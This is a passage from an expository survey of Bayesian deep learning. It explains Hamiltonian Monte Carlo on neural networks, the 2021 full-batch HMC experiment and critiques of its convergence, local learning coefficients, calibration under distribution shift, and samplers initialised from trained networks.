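HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the surface $U(w)$. The particle has a momentum $m$ with one entry per weight, and its total energy is $H(w,m)=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2$. Each sample takes three stages:

1. Draw a fresh momentum, one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for a time $\tau$, using $\tau/\Delta$ leapfrog steps of size $\Delta$. A leapfrog step updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half:
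$$m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\Delta\,m,\qquad m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$
3. Accept the new weights $w'$ with probability $\min\{1,\exp[H(w,m)-H(w',m')]\}$. After a rejection, the old weights count again as the next sample.

Exact motion would conserve energy, so the accept-or-reject test would accept every move. Finite leapfrog steps change the energy slightly, but the test corrects for this, so the chain's long-run distribution is still the posterior.

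In the 1,000-point problem, the particle swings around the centre like a weight on a spring. If it starts one posterior standard deviation (0.032) above the centre with a momentum of 0.5, it is 0.016 above the centre after a quarter of a full swing. This position depends only on the momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Ten leapfrog steps cover the quarter swing using 10,000 example gradients, and they change the energy by about 0.002, which the test almost always accepts. Full-data Langevin dynamics used 20,000 example gradients to reduce the influence of its starting point to a third, and its variance was still 2.6% too large.

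For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, a quarter of an oscillation takes $\tau=\pi\alpha/2$. Izmailov and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the prior's standard deviation. The samples later supported this choice, since most weights varied about as much under the posterior as under the prior. The data therefore constrain most individual weights only weakly, even though they constrain the network's predictions.

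Full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a very small step size $\Delta$ because the energy errors add up across all the weights. In trial runs of 50 iterations on an image classifier, the average acceptance probability was 72% at $\Delta=10^{-5}$, 46% at $5\times10^{-5}$ and 22% at $10^{-4}$. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needs a gradient on the whole training set.

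### The 2021 experiment

The main experiment used a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, which divide evenly among the 512 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) that ran the sampler. Izmailov and colleagues left out data augmentation and used a normalisation method that treats each image separately, so that the likelihood was well defined. They also replaced rectified linear units with a smooth activation function, which raised the sampler's acceptance rate.

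In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues ran three Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) chains from different random starts, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, giving 720 networks. Each sample took about an hour, so a chain took about 12 days. Including the discarded samples, the three chains used about 61 million passes through the data, enough to train 120,000 networks for 500 epochs each. In 2025, Jordahn and colleagues described the experiment as the largest use of HMC on neural networks.

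On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the IMDB film reviews, averaged HMC predictions at a posterior temperature of 1 had higher accuracy and lower NLL than SGD, an ensemble of 50 networks, variational inference and SGLD. On five small regression datasets, HMC generally matched or beat competing methods, including SWAG. These results are evidence against the idea that an accurate posterior average must predict badly, although HMC did worse than SGD on heavily corrupted images.

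### How close the other methods came

Izmailov and colleagues then measured how closely other methods reproduced the HMC predictions, using agreement (the share of test images on which both predict the same class) and total variation (the average distance between their class probabilities). The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. The first row compares one HMC chain with the average of the other two, to show how much HMC chains differ from one another.

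| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% | 92.0% | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps and preconditioner | 87.5% | 91.0% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, independent weights | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
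| SGD, single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

SGHMC with cyclical step sizes came closest to HMC and was just as accurate. The deep ensemble and SGLD were almost equally close to HMC. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble had a lower total variation than SGLD, but the values they report are 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD.

More accurate methods did not always approximate full-batch sampling more closely. The preconditioned sampler was nearly two percentage points less accurate than SGLD, but its total variation was almost the same.

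Variational inference was much further from HMC than the ensemble was, but it used only about 800 epochs of computation, compared with 25,000 for the ensemble and 10,000 for each SGLD chain.

Wilson and Izmailov (2021) used these results in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* to argue against calling ensembles non-Bayesian. They see the model average as an integral that a user must estimate from perhaps 10 to 100 networks. With so few, they argue, exact posterior samples are not desirable, because several might give nearly the same predictions. Networks that each fit well and differ from one another are better, and independent training tends to find them.

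Wilson and Izmailov compared an ensemble and a variational Gaussian with HMC on a small regression problem, using ten HMC chains of 500 samples each as the reference. Each additional ensemble member brought the predictions closer to the reference, while more draws from the variational Gaussian barely helped. This explains why an ensemble can be a good approximation even though, as Wild and colleagues proved, it gives the posterior's peaks the wrong weights. Wilson and Izmailov also claim that ensembles approximate the posterior better than the Laplace method does, but the 2021 comparison with HMC on CIFAR-10 did not include Laplace.

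### A reference that is itself underconfident

Izmailov and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence on CIFAR-10 and found that the methods closest to HMC were not the best calibrated. SGD was very overconfident, while all the other methods, including HMC, were underconfident, meaning that their accuracy was higher than their confidence. The deep ensemble and variational inference were less underconfident than HMC and were the best calibrated. The curves for SGLD and the preconditioned cyclical sampler were closer to HMC's.

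Variational inference therefore seems to be well calibrated on CIFAR-10 partly because it approximates the posterior inaccurately. Aitchison's theory of curated labels would also predict underconfidence from an accurate sampler at a temperature of 1, because the test images are easier than the model assumes. Temperature scaling could correct much of this, so the underconfidence is a weak reason to prefer a less accurate method.

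### A competition to match the samples

In late 2021, a NeurIPS competition ranked methods by how closely their predictions matched those from HMC samples. It drew hundreds of submissions, and its tasks included image recognition, regression and medical imaging. According to the organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021), every entrant had to use the same network design for a given task, such as a version of AlexNet for CIFAR-10.

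The winners, Thomas Möllenhoff and colleagues, combined several fits of an early version of IVON, a variational method. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the leading scores. On CIFAR-10, the winning entry had an agreement of 78.7% and a total variation of 0.198. The runner-up, which combined SWAG with SGLD, had 77.8% and 0.219, and the third-placed entry, a kind of ensemble, had 77.3% and 0.210. These figures are much worse than those for the residual network, but the two sets are not comparable because the architectures differ.

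*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers' account, reports that all the winning entries covered several peaks of the posterior. The success of a variational method suggests that variational inference did badly in the earlier comparison largely because it described only one peak.

### Did the chains reach the posterior?

All these scores depend on the HMC samples being representative of the posterior. HMC is guaranteed to converge to the posterior eventually, but nobody can prove that a particular run was long enough. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that most of the probability could lie in a region their chains never visited.

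They checked convergence with a standard diagnostic, $\hat R$, which compares several chains. For $M$ long chains it is approximately

$$\hat R\approx1+\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\text{variance of the chain averages}}{\text{average variance within a chain}} .$$

If all the chains sample the same distribution, their averages are nearly equal and $\hat R$ is close to 1. With three chains, a value of 1.1 means that the standard deviation of the chain averages is about 0.27 times the standard deviation within a chain. If three chains get stuck around −2, 0 and 2, each with a variance of 1, $\hat R$ is about 6.3.

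Most predictions passed the convergence test. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 test images and 98% on the film reviews. On an artificial regression problem, two chains started from different points gave almost identical predictions. Most weights also had a low $\hat R$, but some had very large values, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over weights.

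Izmailov and colleagues argue that predictions matter more than weights because users never need the weights themselves. Some of the disagreement between different chains' weights may also be harmless, because chains can reach the same hidden neurons in a different order.

Lucius Bushnaq rejected this argument about four years later in a post titled *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*. The posterior is a distribution over weights, and simple functions correspond to far more weight settings than complicated ones, so a correct sampler should spend more time in the larger regions of weight space. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and its networks assign probability 0.9 to an image's true class, while networks in the other region assign it 0.2. The correct average is 0.83. If every chain spent half its time in each region, each chain's average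 would be 0.55, and $\hat R$ would be close to 1 despite the error.

This example shows that chains can agree without having converged. Bushnaq suspects that the chains jump between regions too freely and so give small regions too much weight, but this is unlikely in HMC. If the accept-or-reject test works, a chain that crosses often between two regions will, in the long run, spend the correct proportion of its time in each. It is more plausible that chains cross too rarely, so their starting points determine how much weight each region gets, as in a deep ensemble.

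Bushnaq also became suspicious because HMC seemed to generalise worse than SGD, which should not happen if Bayesian updating is the best way to learn from data. But HMC did worse only on corrupted images, and it was about six points more accurate than a single SGD network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) tested the released samples in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* They counted the images on which all three chains predicted the same class, a stricter measure than comparing one chain with the average of the other two. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but on fewer than 60% when the images were corrupted in certain ways.

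Chains of finite length would disagree somewhat even if they had converged. Sharma and colleagues estimated this disagreement by resampling the first chain to make artificial ones, which agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. They concluded that each chain had explored only part of the posterior and that more chains would probably find new predictions. The comparison exaggerates the problem if successive HMC samples are correlated, because resampling treats them as independent and so understates how much converged chains would differ. Even so, correlation can't easily explain a gap between 94% and 60%.

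A single SGD network is so far from HMC that a moderately better reference would be unlikely to change its position in the fidelity table. But a better reference could easily change the order of the samplers and the deep ensemble, because their total variations from HMC all lie between 0.099 and 0.115, while HMC chains differ from each other by 0.074.

Sharma and colleagues questioned whether all the weights need to be random. They proved that a large enough network with fixed weights and only a few random biases can represent any predictive distribution that varies smoothly enough. A network with a single output needs only one random bias, placed before the last layer.

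They also trained small regression networks normally, then ran HMC on some of the weights while holding the rest at their trained values. On a dataset of about 50 points, sampling only the first layer captured the uncertainty between clusters of data as well as sampling every weight did, and took about a seventh of the time. On standard regression benchmarks, predictions improved as they sampled more weights, then levelled off. If this also holds for large networks, sampling every weight may have little practical benefit even when it is feasible.

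### Sampling around one solution

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, suggest a more modest goal for SG-MCMC of describing the posterior accurately around one trained solution. They point out that existing proofs of convergence to the whole posterior assume a limit on how fast the gradient of $U$ can grow, and that neural networks probably break this limit.

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no activation functions between them. With $N$ layers, its squared-error loss is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, so with two or more layers the gradient grows at least as fast as the cube of the weights. Langevin updates with a fixed step size can then diverge. For example, if $U=w^4/4$ and the step size is 0.01, an update from $w=30$ goes to about −105, and the next goes to about 5,700. A chain that starts near the centre may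 run for a very long time before it gets that far out, but a theorem about its long-run behaviour has to account for the possibility. HMC's accept-or-reject test would reject such moves.

Near one solution, what matters is how many weight settings fit almost as well. Let $V(h)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose expected loss is within $h$ of the minimum. As $h$ shrinks, and ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

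$$V(h)\propto h^{\kappa}.$$

The exponent $\kappa$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss is a bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\kappa=d/2$. In the earlier network with output $w_1w_2$, where the correct output is 1, the good settings form a band along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. Making $h$ a hundred times smaller makes the band ten times narrower, so $\kappa=1/2$. A bowl in two dimensions has $\kappa=1$.

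The coefficient $\kappa$ also affects a region's posterior probability, which was the subject of Bushnaq's objection. In singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning for models with such flat directions, this probability is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}n^{-\kappa}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $L$ is the region's minimum average loss. With 40,960 examples, if two regions have the same minimum loss, the one whose coefficient is lower by 1 is about 40,000 times as probable.

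A sampler can estimate $\kappa$ from how much the loss rises, on average, as the chain moves around the solution $w_0$:

$$\hat\kappa=n\beta\,\bigl(\text{average of }L_n(w)-L_n(w_0)\bigr).$$

Here $L_n$ is the average training loss and $\beta$, which is proportional to $1/\log n$, flattens the likelihood. A normal prior centred on $w_0$ keeps the chain nearby. Computing $\kappa$ exactly is infeasible for most networks, but formulas exist for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland could therefore compare each sampler's estimate with the exact value in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights.

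The comparison covered SGLD, SGHMC, the stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat and two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight, one based on RMSprop and the other on Adam. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a large share of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The two adaptive samplers worked over a wider range of step sizes, gave less variable estimates and more often ranked networks in the correct order of $\kappa$.

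Another practical advantage of the RMSprop version was that its estimates became absurd when the step size was too large, so a user with no correct answer to check against could still notice the problem. The Adam version degraded gradually. On a small language model, where the true coefficients are unknown, SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inconsistent estimates, while the RMSprop version either gave stable ones or failed outright.

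In networks of up to about 10,000 weights, Hitchcock and Hoogland compared samplers at solutions with more and fewer flat directions. SGLD was accurate at solutions with fewer flat directions, where the adaptive samplers overestimated $\kappa$, but it underestimated $\kappa$ at solutions with more of them. A sampler's accuracy may therefore differ between solutions in the same network.

Deep linear networks have only some of the kinds of flat region found in ordinary networks, so the samplers may rank differently on ordinary networks. The benchmark measures the geometry of the posterior but does not test predictions or calibration. No existing theory explains why samplers without convergence guarantees recover the right coefficient.

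## Calibration on shifted and unfamiliar data, 2019–2026

Most of the comparisons so far tested networks on data from the same source as their training data. In practice the test data often change, for example when a camera gets dirty or a clinic sends recordings from a different machine. Under this kind of distribution shift the labels still apply, and a well-calibrated network would lower its confidence as its accuracy fell. Other inputs belong to none of the network's classes, and the best a classifier can do is flag them as unfamiliar. Researchers expected weight posteriors to help in both situations, because networks drawn from a posterior can disagree where the training data did not constrain them.

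### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared seven ways of getting probabilities from a classifier: an ordinary network, temperature scaling, test-time dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, variational inference with independent weights, and versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. They also tested text classifiers and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements from 37 million examples. They shifted the advertising data by replacing a growing share of the category values with random ones.

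Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. The methods had similarly low expected calibration errors (ECE) on mildly corrupted images, but the ensemble had the lowest ECE on heavily corrupted ones. Temperature scaling was still better than no correction, but its ECE rose steeply with the strength of the corruption. On the advertising data it gave a worse Brier score than the uncorrected network.

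A temperature that calibrates a network on clean data can leave it overconfident on corrupted data. Suppose a two-class network typically gives its preferred class a logit 4 higher than the other class, and is right 88% of the time. Dividing the logits by $\tau=2$ gives a confidence of 0.88, which matches the accuracy. If corruption shrinks the difference to 3 and the accuracy to 60%, the same temperature gives a confidence of 0.82. Matching the new accuracy would take $\tau=7.4$, and finding that value requires labelled examples of the corruption.

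Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in single networks did not improve accuracy or calibration at medium and high levels of corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more weights. Five ensemble members gave most of the benefit of 50.

On the advertising data, however, dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble once more than 60% of the category values were random. On MNIST's handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images but the best Brier score by a wide margin on strongly rotated or shifted ones. Variational inference was hard to train on larger problems, though, and did so badly on the advertising data that the published comparison omits it. The two last-layer methods did worse than an ordinary network on corrupted images.

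### Full-batch sampling on corrupted images

The benchmark did not include an accurate sampler. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used one, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and tested its networks on the same 16 kinds of corruption. The table gives averages over all corruptions and strengths. The third column shows how each method's accuracy differs from its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy, corrupted images | Points lost to corruption | Agreement with HMC |
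|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 70.9% | 18.7 | 86.0% (between chains) |
| SGD, single network | 71.0% | 12.4 | 72.0% |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps and preconditioner | 73.4% | 14.0 | 79.7% |
| Variational inference | 75.4% | 11.1 | 75.5% |
| SGHMC, cyclical steps | 76.4% | 13.2 | 80.9% |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 77.0% | 11.5 | 79.3% |
| SGHMC | 78.2% | 11.2 | 79.0% |
| SGLD | 78.8% | 10.5 | 78.0% |

HMC and cyclical SGHMC were the most accurate methods on ordinary images, but HMC was the least accurate on corrupted ones. The two samplers with cyclical step sizes came closest to HMC on corrupted images, and they lost more accuracy than plain SGLD and SGHMC. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that when a Bayesian method improves on SGD on corrupted images, the improvement may be a sign that it approximates the posterior badly.

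On some corruptions the gap was much larger than the average. At the strongest level of pixelation, HMC classified 44% of the images correctly and the single network 69%, although a person could still recognise the objects. HMC's calibration was less clearly poor than its accuracy, since its ECE was better than SGD's on some corruptions and worse on others.

### One pixel that is always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues explained the failure in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

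Consider a corner pixel that is black, with value 0, in every training image of a digit. Let $w$ be the weight from this pixel to one hidden neuron. If the pixel has value $x$, the neuron receives $a+wx$, where $a$ comes from the rest of the image. During training $x=0$, so $w$ has no effect on any prediction and the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule leaves it alone:

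$$p(w\mid D)=p(w)=N(0,\alpha^2).$$

However many images the network sees, they carry no information about $w$, and each posterior sample contains a fresh random draw from the prior.

SGD with weight decay instead shrinks the same weight $w$ until it eventually reaches zero, the peak of the prior, and the pixel no longer affects the network's output. The data contribute no gradient, so only the decay term $\lambda w$ changes $w$, and each step multiplies it by $1-\ell\lambda$ for a learning rate $\ell$. The MNIST experiments used a prior variance of 1/100 with 60,000 images, which corresponds to $\lambda\approx0.0017$. At a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ shrinks to about a third of its starting value in 6,000 steps.

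At test time, noise makes the pixel bright. Suppose the neuron is a rectified linear unit with $a=1$, and the prior has $\alpha=1$. The score of class A is the neuron's output, the score of class B is fixed at 1.5, and B is the correct answer. The two methods then give class A these probabilities:

| Pixel value $x$ | Weight-decayed network ($w=0$) | Posterior average | Neuron's mean output under the posterior |
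|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 4.5 |

If the pixel is bright enough, the posterior average picks the wrong class. The random weight $w$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the neuron cuts off negative inputs, so $w$ raises the neuron's average output. In a regression model whose output is linear in the weights, the positive and negative effects would cancel in the average prediction, and only the uncertainty would grow.

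Always-black pixels are one case of a more general problem, which arises whenever the training inputs don't vary along some direction. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, so the posterior for the difference is just the prior. A convolutional network applies the same small filter everywhere, so no weight belongs to a single pixel, and the problem depends on whether small patches of the images vary in every direction.

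Experiments on MNIST were consistent with this explanation. In the directions where the images hardly vary, the first-layer weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the prior's distribution, while the weights found by SGD were close to zero. Noise added along the 50 directions of least variation worsened the posterior average's predictions but barely affected those of the single SGD network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

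The explanation also fits the pattern across corruptions. Random noise, which breaks equalities between pixels, did some of the worst damage to the Bayesian networks. A convolutional Bayesian network performed well on digits shifted sideways, which leaves the small patches unchanged. This may partly explain why variational inference looked so good in the 2019 MNIST test, which used only rotations and sideways shifts. A fully connected network classified 22% of brightened digits correctly with 100 HMC samples and 23% with 1,200, so a shortage of samples did not cause the poor results.

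### Why rougher approximations escape

A deep ensemble averages several weight-decayed networks, each of which ignores the black pixel. SWAG builds its Gaussian from late SGD iterates, after weight decay has shrunk the irrelevant weights, so its variance in those directions is tiny. Dropout perturbs a network that is itself close to a weight-decayed solution. Networks also usually start with small weights, which provides some of the protection. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that SGD without weight decay was still fairly robust, and that starting from larger weights made it less robust to most corruptions.

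Variational inference with independent weights avoids this problem partly because it understates variance. If the posterior precision in the example of two equal pixels is 1,000 for the (normalised) sum of their weights and 1 for the difference, the factorised Gaussian sets each weight's variance to one over the average precision, about 0.002. The difference then also has a variance of 0.002 instead of 1, and noise in the pixels does little harm. The always-black pixel is the exception, since a factorised Gaussian can match the prior there exactly. On MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, accuracy was 70.6% for a single network, 62.5% for variational inference and 43.2% for HMC. On brightened digits, it was 68.9% for variational inference, 50.6% for the single network and 22.3% for HMC.

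SGLD's lead in the CIFAR-10 table is harder to explain. Its injected noise should eventually spread an unconstrained weight over the whole prior, as HMC does. That takes about $2\alpha^2/\epsilon$ steps for a step size $\epsilon$. A short chain that begins with small weights could stop before then, but the SGLD chains in the 2021 study ran for 10,000 passes through the data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* covers ensembles, SWAG, dropout and variational inference, but not SGLD.

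Cooling the posterior should help too, because tempering the whole posterior also multiplies the prior variance by $T$. At $T=0.01$, a weight that the data don't constrain has a tenth of the standard deviation it has at $T=1$. Izmailov and colleagues found that $T=0.001$ made HMC about as robust as SGD on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise, and guessed that it would also help on corrupted CIFAR-10. The follow-up tested $T=0.01$ with a smaller network, and cooling improved accuracy on the noise corruptions but only marginally over all corruptions.

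### Priors that follow the data

If unconstrained weights keep their prior, a user can choose a prior that is narrow exactly where the data say nothing. The proposed prior for the first layer, called EmpCov, takes its shape from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

$$p(w)=N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ now sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. In a direction where the inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the prior variance is just $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, a pixel value of 10 in the earlier example would disturb the neuron by about 0.1 instead of 10. For convolutional networks, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the image patches. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

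The EmpCov prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST digits with Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10, HMC with EmpCov was the only HMC variant that consistently matched a deep ensemble of ten networks in negative log-likelihood (NLL) and ECE. With the ordinary normal prior, HMC was better than a single network on both measures on average, but much worse than the ensemble on heavily corrupted images.

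Fog and brightness needed a different remedy, because they shift the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights. A large negative shift can switch off the neurons behind that filter. The second proposal, SumFilter, therefore adds a Laplace prior that pulls this sum towards zero. With it, a convolutional Bayesian network matched or beat a single network on all but two MNIST corruptions.

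These gains probably overstate the priors' benefit somewhat, since SumFilter was a response to particular MNIST corruptions and the experiments tested it on those same corruptions. Neither prior removes the problem. On low-contrast CIFAR-10 images, HMC with EmpCov was still less accurate than a single network. EmpCov also did not help when ten pixels revealed the label in every training image but not at test time. In a fully connected network it lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels vary a lot in training, so the prior allows large weights on them. Changing the prior's shape without reference to the data, for example by giving it heavier tails, did not fix the lack of robustness either.

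### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is less demanding than classification under shift because a model only has to be less certain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones, without predicting the right class. The random weights that ruin predictions on noisy digits might even help here, since they make the sampled networks' predictions differ.

Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used the averaged probability of the top class to separate its test images from the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 and from the house numbers of SVHN. The table gives the AUROC:

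| Method | Against CIFAR-100 | Against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly ahead of the ensemble on both. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were built for this task. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes, far outperformed HMC and the ensemble on house numbers. For a user who only wants to catch unfamiliar inputs, these results give little reason to sample a posterior.

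The 2019 benchmark had already shown that a method can detect unfamiliar data well and still be poorly calibrated. Among the methods trained on CIFAR-10, the temperature-scaled network spread its predictions most widely across the classes when tested on house numbers, but it was poorly calibrated on corrupted images. Most methods trained on MNIST gave very confident predictions for images that were not digits.

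Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a Bayesian network's uncertainty about corrupted images does not excuse poor accuracy on them. A slightly noisy picture of a dog is still recognisable, so a model with good uncertainty estimates should not treat it as unfamiliar. They also point out that deep ensembles beat single networks both at classifying shifted data and at detecting unfamiliar data, so there need not be a trade-off between the two.

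### Shifts that arise naturally

Artificial corruptions are convenient, but real shifts tend to change several things at once. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports a large evaluation of Bayesian methods on datasets from WILDS, a collection built around shifts that occur in practice. According to the summary in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study found that averaging over several independently trained solutions often improves both accuracy and calibration, by an amount that depends on the task and the architecture.

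Sørensen and colleagues studied the same question in sleep scoring, where a scorer labels each four-second window of a rodent's brain and muscle recordings as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice and tested on 36 more from the same source, then on five outside cohorts. One cohort had mice with a form of narcolepsy. The other four, which included mutant mice and rats, came from other laboratories that recorded a different kind of brain signal on one of the three channels.

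The study applied nine methods to two networks of roughly a million weights each. One network, U-Sleep, is purely convolutional, and the other, CNN-GRU, adds a recurrent layer that tracks the sequence of windows. Five of the methods started from an already trained network: last-layer Laplace, averaged SGD weights, SWAG, variational inference and SGLD. A sixth trained a Gaussian of fixed width from scratch. The other three combined ten training runs as a plain ensemble, ten sets of averaged weights, or ten SWAG Gaussians.

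On ordinary test recordings the gains were modest. The single U-Sleep network had an NLL of 0.186, and the best method reached 0.133. On the outside cohorts all the scores were worse and the methods were further apart. The table gives averages over the five cohorts for a selection of the methods:

| Method | U-Sleep: NLL | ECE | CNN-GRU: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.481 | 0.077 | 0.423 | 0.071 |
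| Temperature scaling | 0.460 | 0.072 | 0.396 | 0.071 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.481 | 0.077 | 0.423 | 0.071 |
| Variational inference | 0.415 | 0.100 | 0.390 | 0.082 |
| SWAG | 0.376 | 0.055 | 0.361 | 0.070 |
| SGLD | 0.362 | 0.062 | 0.375 | 0.067 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.047 | 0.347 | 0.066 |
| Ten SWAG Gaussians | 0.311 | 0.048 | 0.352 | 0.072 |

Temperature scaling changed the single U-Sleep network's predictions only slightly because the network was already well calibrated on recordings from the training source, with an ECE of 0.017. The overconfidence appeared only in the outside cohorts, which were not used to fit the temperature. The last-layer Laplace approximation did not change the predictions at the reported precision.

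SWAG and SGLD each cut the NLL by about a fifth to a quarter on U-Sleep, and by roughly half as much on the other network. Both start from a single trained network, so they suit cases where ten training runs are too many. Ensembles did better still. On U-Sleep, the ensemble lowered the NLL by 38%, and the ten SWAG Gaussians raised the macro F1 score (the average over classes of a measure that balances missed and false detections) from 76.0 to 82.5. On the other network, the ensemble raised F1 less, from 77.1 to 79.7, and hardly any method improved the ECE.

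The benefit of adding a Gaussian around each ensemble member is less clear. The ten SWAG Gaussians had the best average rank by NLL across all cohorts, 4.4 against 6.7 for the plain ensemble, but the plain ensemble had the lower average NLL on the outside cohorts for both networks. Jordahn and colleagues had earlier found that such additions can improve scores on unfamiliar data but worsen them on ordinary data.

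These figures are noisy. Two of the cohorts have only four recordings, yet each counts as much in the average as the cohort with 28. The single U-Sleep network's NLL has a 95% interval of ±0.149 over five training runs, wider than the gap between its NLL and that of SWAG or SGLD. The ensembles' intervals are much narrower, partly because Sørensen and colleagues drew all their ensembles from the same pool of 20 networks. Since the species, laboratory and equipment changed together in some cohorts, it is impossible to tell which change made the predictions worse.

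They also tested whether the entropy of the averaged prediction was useful for practical decisions. For telling outside recordings from familiar ones, the best averaging methods raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.83 on U-Sleep and from 0.75 to 0.85 on the other network. But two older sleep-scoring programs reached 0.86 and 0.88 on the same task, even though their NLLs on the outside cohorts were far worse (0.863 and 0.676).

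Averaging was most useful for deciding which windows to hand to a human. This can be measured by the error rate on the windows that remain after the most uncertain ones are set aside, averaged over every possible cut-off. For U-Sleep, ten SWAG Gaussians reduced this average from 0.054 to 0.026. Averaging did not help find windows on which two human scorers disagreed. AUROC on that task stayed between 0.71 and 0.77 for every method, including the single networks, and splitting the entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts brought no consistent improvement.

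## Samplers started from trained networks, 2024–2026

The SGLD chains in the sleep-scoring study started from an ordinary trained network and stayed close to it, but they still cut the NLL on outside recordings. Since 2024 several groups have built on this idea by training several networks normally, running a short sampling chain from each, and averaging all the saved networks. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) established this workflow on small networks, calling it a Bayesian deep ensemble.

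### What a trained start saves

A chain that begins at random weights has to find a region of high probability before its samples are useful. If the chain in the 1,000-point problem starts 1 unit above the centre, or about 32 posterior standard deviations, SGLD with a step size of $10^{-6}$ needs about 6,900 steps to come within one standard deviation, while SGD with a learning rate of $1.98\times10^{-5}$ needs about 170. An optimiser can take large steps because its intermediate weights are not used as samples.

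The search is even harder in neural networks because a chain can get stuck in a region of low probability. According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling used to take 10 or 100 times as long as training, but it takes about as long as training when the chains start from a good point. The chains never interact, so they can run in parallel.

A trained network is not a typical draw from the posterior, so each chain still needs a warm-up, whose samples the user discards.

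The workflow is not claimed to cover the whole posterior. A chain of a few thousand steps rarely leaves the region where it starts, so the combined samples generally give the regions the wrong relative probabilities, as a deep ensemble does. Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks on a realistic computing budget, but they defend sampling as a better approximation than the alternatives.

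### Sweeping the minibatches forwards and backwards

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduced the error that minibatches cause by changing the order in which the sampler uses them. Their method, SMS-UBU, starts from Langevin dynamics with momentum, the process that SGHMC also approximates:

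$$dw=v\,dt,\qquad dv=-\nabla U(w)\,dt-\gamma v\,dt+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,dW ,$$

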